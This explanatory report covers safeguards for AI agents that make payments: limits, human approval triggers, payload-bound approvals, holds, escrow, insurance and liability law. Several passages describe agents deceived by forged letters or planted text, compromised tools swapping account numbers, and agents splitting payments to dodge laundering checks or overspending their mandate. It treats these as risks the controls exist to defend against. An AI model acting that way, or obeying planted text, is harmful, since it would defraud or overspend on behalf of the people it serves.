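A firm can use the rule as a model for its own limits, but the rule doesn't replace them. It applies to brokers, who set client limits mainly to protect themselves, so a client with a $10 million limit may be unable to afford a $500,000 loss. The rule also doesn't cover supplier payments or transfers from a company's own cryptocurrency wallet. It requires controls to be "reasonably designed" but doesn't specify how high the limits should be, so a broker can have every control in the table and still set the limits badly.

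### How limits fail

The account that collected Knight Capital's unwanted shares in 2012 had a $2 million limit, but the SEC later found that no automatic control enforced it. Within 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Limits for agents can be empty in the same way. Louck and colleagues found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents, the one for customers who are present, leaves every limit blank. The software accepts this because a purchase cannot break a limit that doesn't exist. A developer who starts from that sample may assume the protection is working.

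Units are another source of error. AP2's documentation requires developers to state the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If a developer entered a $20,000 cap as 2,000,000 cents and the software read the number as dollars, it would allow payments of up to $2 million. Staff can catch both kinds of mistake by requesting a test payment just above each limit and confirming that the check refuses it.

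A limit that is too tight also fails, because staff find ways around it. Suppose the example company needs to make an average of two payments a day to new or changed accounts. If each is for $5,000 and they arrive independently, more than four will fall due on about 5% of days, or 13 days a year, and the $20,000 cap will delay some of them. If the average is four a day, the cap will delay payments on 37% of days. Employees under pressure from unpaid suppliers may then start marking accounts as verified without phoning anyone, which puts those payments under the $2.5 million cap.

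Gong argues that controls on agents are valuable because they expand the set of actions a firm can safely delegate. By that standard, a cap that regularly blocks legitimate payments is badly chosen. The firm could verify new accounts faster, or allow temporary increases to the cap that a second employee approves and that expire automatically.

Warnings that staff can dismiss are even weaker. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling.

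Some harmful payments stay within every limit. Mao and colleagues describe agents splitting payments to stay below the amounts that trigger money laundering checks. Each payment looks normal, and the pattern is visible only in the total over days or weeks. A monthly cap on each supplier would catch some of these cases, but a criminal can use several suppliers.

The purpose test is only as reliable as the records it uses. If the example company let its agent create purchase orders as well as pay invoices, the agent could approve its own spending. It might misread a request for 50 chairs, order 5,000 from an approved supplier, and pay in instalments of less than $25,000. The payee, the amounts and the purchase order would all match. To stop the order, someone who knows how many chairs the company needs would have to check it before the agent placed it.

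## Deciding when a person must approve

The order for 5,000 chairs would pass every limit at the example company, but an office manager who saw it would probably stop it. People know things that aren't in the company's records, but they are slow and get bored. The company therefore has to choose which actions a person must approve, and make sure the agent's software does what the person approved.

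### The cost of checking everything

Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to compare a payment with its invoice and purchase order. Reviewing all 400 payments would take 20 hours a day, so the company would need at least three reviewers. At $50 an hour (another invented figure), the reviews would cost $1,000 a day. Ordinary errors cost only $950 a day, so the company would lose money on full review even if the reviewers caught every error.

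The reviewers would not catch every error. If one payment in 2,000 were wrong, they would review one wrong payment every five working days, after about 100 hours of checking correct ones.

If the policy check sends only 8% of payments to a person, the 32 reviews take 96 minutes and cost $80 a day. The other 368 payments go out without waiting. This works only if the 8% contains most of the dangerous payments.

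### Choosing the triggers

An approval trigger is a condition that makes the policy check hold an action until a person approves it. For ordinary errors, a review is worth its cost if

chance the payment is wrong × amount × share lost × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review

Three minutes of a reviewer's time costs $2.50. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors and the company loses 95% of misdirected money, a payment with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong is worth reviewing if it exceeds about $6,600. If one in 100 payments to new payees is wrong, the threshold for those falls to about $330, so the company should review nearly all of them. For regular suppliers, it can set the threshold well above $6,600, because they usually return overpayments.

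The example company might choose these triggers:

| Trigger | Example setting | Payments a day | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payee | First payment to a new or changed account | 2 | Fraud by an established supplier |
| Amount | More than $15,000 to one supplier within a week | 12 | Many small thefts through different suppliers |
| Irreversibility | A deposit before delivery, or a supplier the company won't use again | 6 | Errors in payments that only look recoverable |
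| Unusual pattern | An invoice more than three times the supplier's usual amount, or two in one week | 15 | A criminal who raises the amounts slowly |

Three payments a day meet two conditions, which leaves 32 to review. The amount trigger uses a weekly total because a limit on single payments would miss a large invoice split into smaller payments. The company also needs triggers for actions that aren't payments, such as changing a supplier's bank details or placing a large order.

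If the 32 payments contain 60% of the errors, about one in 267 of them is wrong, and the reviewer encounters an error after about 13 hours of checking instead of 100. The remaining errors go out unreviewed and cost about $95,000 a year. Widening the triggers would reduce that cost but give the reviewer more correct payments to check.

The agent should not decide which payments need approval. The Financial Stability Board's June draft describes one way to bring in a person, in which the system scores its confidence in an answer and a low score alerts someone. This can help when the agent is unsure, but an agent that has accepted a forged letter may give the criminal's account number a high score. The company can let the agent request extra reviews, as long as it can't cancel reviews that the policy check requires.

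The draft also suggested that people spot-check the output of generative AI. Random checks are a poor way to catch individual errors at the example company, because only about one unflagged payment in 4,600 is wrong. A reviewer who checked ten a day would see an error about once every two years. Random checks are better for noticing when the triggers have stopped working. If 1% of unflagged payments became wrong, a month of samples would have about an 87% chance of including at least one wrong payment.

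### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report the occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed a noticeably larger share after the first half hour.

Rarity makes this worse. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. At the example company, wrong payments are 20 times rarer than that. Reading an invoice differs from scanning an image, so the 30% doesn't apply directly, but it is a good reason not to assume that a reviewer will catch nearly everything.

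Some of these misses may be slips. In a similar experiment, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, although Wolfe and colleagues later found that it persisted in harder searches. Holding each approved payment for a few minutes, so the reviewer can take back the approval, would cause little disruption and might catch the slips.

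Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. An accounts clerk who sees "supplier confirmed, safe to pay" above an invoice is in a similar position and probably has less training than a radiologist.

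According to the Financial Stability Board's draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Reviewers judged on how many payments they process per hour have an incentive not to phone a supplier to check one. The Board suggested that firms reward the quality of reviewers' decisions and investigate rubber-stamping, where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations.

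The approval rate alone won't reveal rubber-stamping, however, because a perfect reviewer at the example company would approve 266 of every 267 payments, or 99.6%, almost the same as someone who approves everything. Time per decision is a better clue, since nobody can compare an invoice with a purchase order in four seconds.

A more direct test is to add false payments to the queue. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the company added one test payment a day, about one item in 33 would be wrong, so the reviewer would have something to find. The signing service must block these payments even if the reviewer approves them.

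The tests would also measure how much protection the reviews provide. If a reviewer caught 29 test payments in a row, which would take about six weeks, the company could be 95% confident of a catch rate of at least 90% on errors like those in the tests. If the company relied on review instead of its $20,000 cap on new accounts, a 90% catch rate would keep the average loss over the worst 1% of days within the directors' $50,000 limit, but at a 70% catch rate that average would be at least $57,000.

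### What the approver must see

A useful approval screen shows the facts that could change the decision. For a supplier payment, these are:

- the payee's name and full account number, with the date the account was verified and who verified it
- the amount, and how it compares with the purchase order and earlier payments
- the original invoice, not a description of it
- the trigger that stopped the payment
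- whether the company could get the money back

The policy check should take these facts from records that the agent can't edit. It should also put the trigger near the top, so that a reviewer who sees "first payment to this account" knows to spend the three minutes checking the account rather than the arithmetic.

The reviewer can read the agent's explanation after looking at the evidence, because a reviewer who reads a recommendation first is likely to look for reasons to agree with it. The explanation is still worth including, since the agent may have noticed something the reviewer would miss, such as a misspelt email address.

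The reviewer also needs a way to postpone the decision. If the only buttons are "approve" and "reject", someone who is unsure about a regular supplier's invoice will tend to approve it, because rejecting it may cause an argument. A third button could hold the payment while a colleague calls the supplier.

### Approving the exact payment

A payload is the data that a program sends to carry out an action, such as the account number and amount in a payment instruction. A payload-bound approval is valid only for the exact payee, amount and account that the approver saw. At the example company, it could work like this:

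1. The policy check fixes the details of the payment, including the account number, amount, currency and invoice number.
2. It calculates a hash of them, a short code that changes completely if any detail changes.
3. It shows the details to the approver on a screen that the agent can't alter.
4. The approver signs the hash with a key on a separate device.
5. The signing service calculates the hash again from the instruction it is about to send. If the two codes differ, it refuses to pay.

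The approval should work only once and expire soon, perhaps after an hour. Otherwise a deceived agent could reuse an old approval to pay the same invoice again.

Since 2019, EU rules have required banks to show the payer the amount and payee for most online payments, and to use a code tied to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

Approving the agent's summary gives none of this protection, because the bank never receives the summary. The agent might write "Pay our usual packaging supplier $5,000 for invoice 1047" while its tool call contains a criminal's account number. The agent needn't be lying. A forged letter may have convinced it that the account belongs to the supplier, or a compromised tool may change the number after the person clicks "approve".

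In February 2025, thieves used this gap to steal about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. No AI agent was involved. Bybit required several people to sign transfers from its main ether wallet. The thieves altered the web page the signers used to show a routine transfer, while the signers' devices received an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Each signature was cryptographically valid for the harmful instruction. The devices displayed that instruction in a form so hard to read that the signers relied on the web page.

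Binding an approval to the payload is not enough unless the approver can also read it. This is easy for an ordinary bank payment because the important details fit on a phone screen. It is much harder for a blockchain instruction that runs a program, so a company may do better to block unfamiliar programs than to ask staff to interpret them.

If a manager approves 32 payments together, the approval should cover only that exact list, and adding or replacing a payment should cancel the approval. A manager who sees only the total of $160,000 could miss that someone has substituted a different recipient account.

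Payload-bound approval doesn't show that the payment is correct. If the supplier's record already contains a criminal's account number, the approver will authorize the payment unless someone phones the supplier to check the number.

### Two errors at Citibank

Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. In August 2020, it meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, because the payment also repaid the loan's principal years early.

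Citibank's software could make the intended payment only if staff processed it as a full repayment and redirected the principal to an internal account. Redirecting the principal required filling in three fields, but staff filled in only one. A contractor entered the payment, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager approved it, all believing that one field was enough.

The software showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning looked normal. The payment would have been much harder to approve if the screen had shown "$900 million to outside accounts, $0 to the internal account".

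Adding approvers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss one error in five and their mistakes are independent, both miss an error 4% of the time. If they misunderstand the software in the same way, both miss it 20% of the time, and the second reviewer makes people more confident without catching any more errors. At the example company, two people who rely on the same agent's explanation could easily share its mistake.

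Citibank noticed the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. A federal judge ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it, because the payment had discharged a real debt and they had no reason to suspect a mistake. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, more than two years after the payment.

Citigroup made a far larger error in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. An employee had used a backup system that pre-filled the amount field with zeros, which the user had to delete. A second employee approved the entry. A third noticed the error about 90 minutes after it posted, and the bank reversed it within hours.

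Human approval failed in both cases. The larger error cost almost nothing because the $81 trillion was only an entry in the bank's own ledger, which the bank could correct without anyone else's consent, while the Revlon payment had reached other firms. This is a strong argument for basing approval triggers on irreversibility as well as amount. The larger error also shows that basic checks on amounts should not be left to people. The mistaken credit was more than 30 times the bank's total assets, and an automated policy check comparing the two would have blocked it.

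### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune, the board said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, and called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. The guidance lists 12 voluntary practices, and human oversight is the tenth. DIGIT reported that large firms and those using AI in critical functions may need more extensive safeguards than smaller ones.

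The June draft had already suggested that one or two people approve transactions above a set value. It also suggested checkpoints for high-risk actions and for steps outside the task a person originally set. A stricter option was to keep agents away from payment systems and have a person carry out each payment. For the example company, that would mean going back to having people carry out 400 payments a day.

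The draft listed several forms of oversight. Under "human-in-the-loop", a person approves every decision, which the Board considered suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. Under "human-on-the-loop", people step in periodically or when something seems wrong. Under "human-in-command", people decide how much autonomy a system gets and set its boundaries. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reported that the draft favoured human-in-command for agents, because reviewing every decision doesn't scale.

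Triggers combine these forms. The example company's directors set the limits and the conditions for approval, staff approve the 32 payments that meet those conditions, and the agent handles the rest. If a firm chose only "human-in-command", it would have limits, but nobody would check an unusual payment that fell within them.

A firm needs a person to approve some irreversible payments in advance, even if it has settled who is accountable for them, because accountability operates mostly after a loss. A director who accepts full responsibility for a $2 million payment to a criminal still can't get the money back. Some regulators place less emphasis on approval. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. The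 evidence on vigilance partly supports them, since a tired reviewer may approve payments without checking them well enough to add much protection.

The "synthetic employees" wording that the Board dropped came with advice to adapt human resources controls to agents. That advice could have led firms to relax their triggers too early. A manager may reasonably raise a clerk's approval limit after a year of good work, because the clerk's character and knowledge carry over to the next year. A year without errors is weaker evidence about an agent, because its supplier may replace the underlying model overnight. It is also little evidence of how the agent would respond to the first criminal who targets it. The company should loosen a trigger only after testing the current version of the agent, and restore it when the version changes.

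### The case for leaving the details to firms

The Financial Stability Board's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists comments from groups including the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks. In its response, JPMorgan Chase supported a risk-based approach that firms can scale. The bank said it was already adapting its governance to agents, with practices that include "escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions", limits on what agents may do, and ways for people to override them. It considered these practices broadly consistent with the Board's draft.

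There is a good case against setting the same approval triggers for every organization. If a regulator required approval above $10,000, a bank's treasury department might have to review every payment it makes, and reviewing thousands of safe payments would leave it less attention for the dangerous ones. A small charity, meanwhile, could lose most of its savings in payments below the threshold. Criminals would also know the figure and stay below it.

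Flexible guidance lets a firm set its approval trigger so high that it never stops a payment, and still say that it has one. The guidance is also voluntary. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* described the FSB's draft as practices that firms "can consider adopting", although a supervisor investigating a loss could still ask why a firm hadn't adopted them. Regulators could let firms choose which payments to review but ask them to show what share of test errors their reviewers catch. A firm would then have to produce evidence of its own weak triggers or careless reviewers.

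### Outside agents at the large banks

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America restricted agents that customers get from other companies and use to act on their bank accounts. A bank can set approval triggers for its own agents and test its own reviewers, but it can't do either for a customer's agent. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank may not know whether the customer has seen the payment. After a theft, the customer, the bank and the agent's developer may disagree about who should bear the loss.

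Critics accuse the banks of protecting their deposits. Many customers leave money in accounts that pay little or no interest because moving it is a nuisance, and an agent could move it every day. If the example company had an average of $1 million it didn't need immediately, moving it from an account paying nothing to one paying 4% would earn $40,000 a year. The bank would lose a cheap source of funds and might have to borrow at market rates to replace it.

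The two explanations are compatible, since a restriction can prevent fraud and also keep deposits in place. Payload-bound approval offers a way to tell them apart. A bank could let an outside agent prepare a transfer but send the money only after the customer confirms the exact account and amount in the bank's own app. The agent would never need the customer's password. The customer could still be deceived about who owns the account, but that risk already exists when people set up transfers themselves. A bank that refused transfers on those terms would find it harder to defend the refusal on security grounds.

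## Delaying, reversing and insuring payments

Some wrong payments will get past both the limits and the reviewer. The example company can still reduce what they cost by delaying when the money leaves its control, or by arranging in advance for someone else to cover the loss.

### Holding a payment before release

A hold is a fixed wait between approving a payment and sending it to the bank. The example company could hold every first payment to a new or changed account for 24 hours:

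1. The policy check approves the payment and records the earliest time at which the signing service may send it.
2. The software tells the supplier about the new bank details, using contact details the company already had.
3. Staff look through the held payments and can cancel any of them.
4. After 24 hours, the signing service sends whatever nobody has cancelled.

The agent can't shorten the hold. Staff don't need the recipient's consent to cancel, because the money is still in the company's account.

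Suppose 60% of wrong payments go to new payees and the hold catches half of those. The expected daily loss then falls by 30%, from $950 to $950 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = $665.

The hold saves $285 a day and delays about two payments a day to new or changed accounts, so it is worthwhile if a day's delay costs less than about $142 per payment. A late fee of 1.5% a month on a $5,000 invoice is only $2.50 a day. The cost is much higher if a new supplier won't ship until it is paid and a production line stops. The company can avoid most late payments by starting the 24-hour hold when the invoice arrives, not when it falls due.

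If the company held all 400 payments and caught half of the other errors, it would save another $190 a day. That is about 48 cents for each extra payment delayed, less than the late fee.

The $285 estimate may be too optimistic because it implies that 6% of payments to new payees are wrong. At 1%, the figure used earlier to set review thresholds, the hold would save about $48 a day. Savings from different controls also overlap. If a reviewer already catches 80% of the errors in payments to new payees, the hold can act only on the rest, and the estimate falls to $57.

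Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

### When delay does harm

A trader who borrows from a broker to buy shares must keep cash or securities, known as margin, in the account as collateral. If prices fall, the broker may make a margin call, demanding more cash by a deadline that can be only hours away. Suppose a firm with a $10 million position gets a call for $500,000 by noon, but its agent's payment is held for 24 hours. The broker may then sell the position. If the sale brings in 3% less than the firm could otherwise have got, the delay costs $300,000.

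Delays can also increase losses on stop-loss orders, which are meant to limit losses by selling once the price falls to a set level. If an agent tries to sell 10,000 shares at $45 and the firm's software holds the order for an hour while the price drops to $41, the firm loses another $40,000.

A firm can exempt payments to particular destinations from the delay. Margin payments, for example, always go to the broker, and staff can verify the broker's account months in advance. A person can approve the price and number of shares for a stop-loss order when the agent sets it up, so the sale needs no further approval when the price falls. Letting the agent skip the delay by marking a payment as urgent would be a poor alternative, because criminals often claim urgency.

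### Agreeing a clearance period with another firm

A hold works only until the money leaves the company. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that are outside the reach of any single organisation's controls. Firms can address some of these failures by agreeing on a clearance period, a fixed time after a transaction during which either side can cancel without penalty.

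Suppose the example company mistakenly orders 5,000 chairs and a furniture maker's agent accepts the order within a second. With a 24-hour clearance period, the order remains provisional until the next day, so the furniture maker doesn't start work and the company doesn't pay before then. An office manager who notices the mistake that afternoon can cancel the order.

Clearance periods have to be coordinated along a supply chain. If the furniture maker's agent immediately buys $100,000 of timber on terms that allow one hour to cancel, and the chair order falls through after five hours, the furniture maker is left with timber it doesn't need. It could wait for its customer's clearance period to end before buying, but then a chain of four such orders would take four days.

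### Escrow and reserved funds

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller proves delivery. The example company deposits $5,000, and the supplier sees the deposit and ships the goods. When the warehouse confirms their arrival, the escrow holder pays the supplier. If no proof arrives by the deadline, the company gets its money back.

Escrow protects a buyer against invoices for goods that don't exist, but it may not stop a criminal from diverting the payment for real goods, because after delivery the escrow holder pays whatever account its instructions name. The buyer and seller should fix the account number when they open the escrow, so that a later email can't change it.

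Hotels use a lighter arrangement. At check-in, the hotel asks the guest's card issuer to reserve, say, $500. This reduces the guest's available credit, but no money moves. At checkout, the hotel collects the $420 the guest owes, and the issuer releases the other $80.

An agent can reserve money to avoid leaving a plan half finished. If it needs parts from three suppliers and each part is useless without the others, it can reserve the price of all three and pay only when every supplier confirms it has stock. If one can't deliver, the agent cancels the reservations. However, the company can't spend the money on anything else while it is reserved.

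### Offsetting a mistake

A firm can sometimes offset a mistaken transaction with another one, for example by selling shares it bought by mistake. If it overpays a regular supplier, it can deduct the excess from later payments. Suppose an agent pays $15,000 on a $5,000 invoice from a supplier that bills $5,000 a week. The firm can recover the excess by withholding the next two payments. If the supplier goes bankrupt first, the firm has to claim the money alongside the other creditors.

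Before an agent corrects a mistaken transaction, a person or separate software should check the correction. An agent that mistook its purchase of 10,000 shares for a sale would try to fix the error by buying 10,000 more.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), published in April 2026, combines escrow, collateral and insurance in one set of rules. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a complement to work on making models more reliable, because no training method can rule out failure. Two of the paper's seven authors work at t54, the company that publishes the standard's software.

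If a customer risks only the agent's fee, for example when ordering a report, ARS simply puts the fee in escrow. If the agent has to handle the customer's money before anyone can check the result, the customer can also buy cover from an underwriter, a firm that takes on a risk for a price. In one example, a customer called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. Andy's assistant agent and the firm that will make the exchange sign an agreement stating the task, the deadline, the $2 fee and how to judge success.
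2. The assistant locks the $2 fee in escrow.
3. The exchange firm asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes a premium of 20 cents and requires $1 of collateral, a deposit the firm can lose if it fails.
4. Andy pays the premium and the firm deposits the collateral. If either refuses, the job stops unless Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk.
5. The $10 goes to the firm after the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter have approved the transfer.
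6. The firm exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt, which an evaluator compares with the agreement.
7. If the job succeeded, the firm receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim for his loss, up to the policy's limit.

If the whole $10 disappeared and the policy covered it, the collateral would supply $1 and the underwriter $9.

ARS leaves pricing to each underwriter. For their simulation, Hua and colleagues used this formula:

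premium = p × (1 − c) × amount × (1 + λ)

Here p is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure and c is the share of the amount that the collateral covers. The loading, λ, is an extra charge for costs and profit. The collateral share rises with the estimated risk:

c = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(p − m)))

The firm must deposit half the amount when p equals m, and s sets how sharply the requirement rises around that point. The settings tested in the simulation included an m of 20% and an s of 10. With those values, the firm would have to deposit about $600 in collateral for a $5,000 payment by an agent that fails once in 2,000 payments, and the premium would be about $3.52 with a 60% loading.

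The example company would pay about $1,400 a day to insure its 400 daily payments against losses that average $950 a day. Like most insurance, this makes sense only as protection against days with very large losses. The agent's supplier would also have to deposit about $240,000 to cover one day's payments.

### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs, with a typical amount at risk of about $55 and an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter charged no loading (a markup over expected claims), 44.6% of customers bought cover and customers' losses fell by 61%. A loading that doubled the premium reduced those figures to 12.6% and 24%.

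The underwriter ended with a deficit of $1,412 when it charged no loading (a markup on expected claims), and did best with a loading of 60%, finishing with $9,431. Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter needs some loading to survive. This is almost certainly right, since a premium equal to expected claims breaks even only on average and leaves nothing to cover a run of unusually high claims.

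The 61% overstates the benefit to customers because the simulation doesn't count their premiums as a loss. In another set of runs, customers' losses fell by up to 91% when the underwriter badly underestimated the risk. Cover was then so cheap that as many as 82% of customers bought it, and in the worst case the underwriter lost $67,483. The simulation still treated every insured customer as fully repaid, although a bankrupt underwriter would not repay them all in full.

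Hua and colleagues also report that requiring collateral prevents some risky jobs. Their figures for this effect contradict each other, so its size is unclear. They assumed a 15% failure rate, and their simulation shows how the rules interact but not what it would cost to insure a real agent.

### How escrow and insurance fail

Escrow works only if someone can tell whether the seller has delivered. A courier's scan proves that a box arrived, but not that it contained the right chairs. In Andy's case, the bank's receipt proves that the exchange took place, but whether the rate was fair depends on what the agreement required. Gong includes proof of delivery in the information a market needs about an agent's payments, along with who authorised them. If another AI agent evaluates the proof, a dishonest seller can try to deceive it with planted text. Hua and colleagues leave open which disputes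 software should settle and which need a person or a court.

An underwriter can run out of money when many claims arrive together. Suppose it insures 100 companies like the example one. Ordinary errors cost them about $23.75 million a year in total, and with a 60% loading the underwriter collects $38 million in premiums. If the errors are independent, the yearly total will rarely differ from the average by more than 3%, so the $14.25 million surplus should be ample. But a faulty model update that misdirects a whole day's payments at just eight of the companies would add $15.2 million in claims, which is more than the surplus.

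Hua and colleagues' simulation couldn't show this because each job failed independently. An underwriter can protect itself by capping what it pays for a single event, but its customers would then bear the rest of the loss when they most needed cover.

Insurance can also make customers less careful. At the example company, reviewing 32 payments a day costs $80. If those payments contain 60% of the errors and the reviewer catches 80% of them, the reviews prevent losses of $456 a day. A fully insured company would save $80 a day by dropping the reviews, but its insurer would pay out an extra $456 a day.

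The usual remedy is an excess (called a deductible in the United States), a part of each loss that the customer bears. The company has a reason to keep the reviews if it bears more than 80 ÷ 456, or about 18%, of each loss, so an excess of $1,000 on each $4,750 loss would be enough. Collateral gives the firm that supplies the agent a similar incentive, if the deposit is large enough that losing it would matter to the firm.

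### Who bears the loss that remains

When nobody has bought insurance, the law and the payment system's rules decide who bears the loss. The answer depends heavily on how the payment went wrong:

| What happened | US consumer bank account | US credit card | UK consumer bank transfer | US business transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the password and makes a payment | The bank bears most of it if the customer reports it in time | The card issuer, above $50 | Usually the bank | Usually the business, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |
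| The agent exceeds its mandate | Probably the customer | Probably the customer, unless the seller broke its side of the deal | Probably the customer | The business |
| A criminal deceives the agent | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Usually the business |

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, limit how much a consumer can lose to unauthorized electronic transfers from a bank account. Benton (2025) explains the limits in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. If the customer still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, there is no limit on losses from later transfers. The bank can't charge the customer more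 for being careless, even for writing the PIN on the card.

These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* classify a transfer as unauthorised if it was made with login details that a criminal stole or tricked the customer into revealing. But if a customer willingly gives someone a card or password and that person spends more than agreed, the customer usually bears the loss. Later transfers are protected once the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

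The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies this exception to AI agents. It explains that the law presumes a transfer is authorised if the customer gave the agent credentials, even when the agent does something the customer never intended. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats the question as less settled, asking whether connecting an agent to an account counts as handing over a card or password. A customer who loses $800 to a thief with a stolen password may be liable for only $50, but might be liable for all $800 if the thief got the money by deceiving the customer's agent.

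Credit cards offer somewhat better protection. The $50 limit on the cardholder's liability doesn't apply if the spender had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which Goodwin says arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The cardholder can still dispute a purchase if the seller failed to deliver as agreed. The card networks' rules go further than the law. They remove the cardholder's liability for unauthorised payments and add chargeback rights, and merchants' fees pay for this.

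Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities up to £85,000 if a criminal deceives them into sending a bank transfer, unless the victim was grossly negligent. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* (2025) argues that this scheme, like the US and EU rules, assumes that a human decides to pay. It is therefore unclear whether a customer counts as deceived when only the agent read the false message. The scheme does not cover an agent's mistake if no scam was involved.

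The example company has the least protection. US consumer rules don't cover business transfers, and the company is far too large for the UK scheme. A US company and its bank normally agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company usually bears the loss, even from a payment it didn't authorise. The company may have a claim against the agent's supplier, but software contracts commonly cap damages. If the cap were one year's fees of $60,000, the company would recover about a quarter of the $237,500 it could lose in an hour.

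### An authorised payment that nobody wanted

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's agent. The customer authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

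Payment disputes usually depend on whether the customer authorised the payment and whether the merchant kept its side of the deal. Both are true here, so the customer has no clear claim. A signed mandate helps only if it recorded the dates, the beach and the bags as well as the budget.

Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, said the company would apply the same basic rules to AI agents' purchases as to any others. He added that this might change if both sides acted properly but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem" (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*). Visa is collecting more data on these purchases to prevent such problems, but Forestell didn't say who would pay when they occur.

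### What banks, consumer advocates and agent providers want

The Consumer Bankers Association, the main US trade group for consumer banking, warns that customers may be liable for their agents' mistakes but doesn't call for immediate new regulation. It suggests that the industry consider private rules, like those of the card networks, that would bind developers and merchants as well as banks. Payment companies take a similar view. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) quotes the head of their trade group, who told Congress in January that many existing principles, including those on consent and liability, apply to agents.

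Consumer advocates are less satisfied with the existing law. Rust (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, calls the law's protection for scam victims "at best thin". In August, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that consumer protection principles should apply to AI throughout consumer finance.

Agent providers have so far relied on human approval and existing card rules. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI said that its payment service, launched in November, requires a security check for every purchase and preserves card protections for eligible disputes. Wagman notes that OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to merchants. Customers who confirm each purchase have a chance to catch mistakes, such as a booking for the wrong weekend, before paying. But Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let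 Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects customers to delegate more over time.

In September, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said that businesses using agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). That helps a customer harmed by a company's agent, but doesn't settle who pays when the customer's own agent makes a mistake. In November, a New York enforcement attorney went further and said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

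Wagman, who runs an AI company, doubts that private rules will settle who bears a loss, because everyone writing them would prefer it to fall on someone else. The card networks are a partial counterexample, since they accepted more liability than the law required. They did so because customers' trust brought them business and they could pass the cost on to merchants. Some of the new payment systems for agents may compete on low fees, which would leave them less money for such protection.

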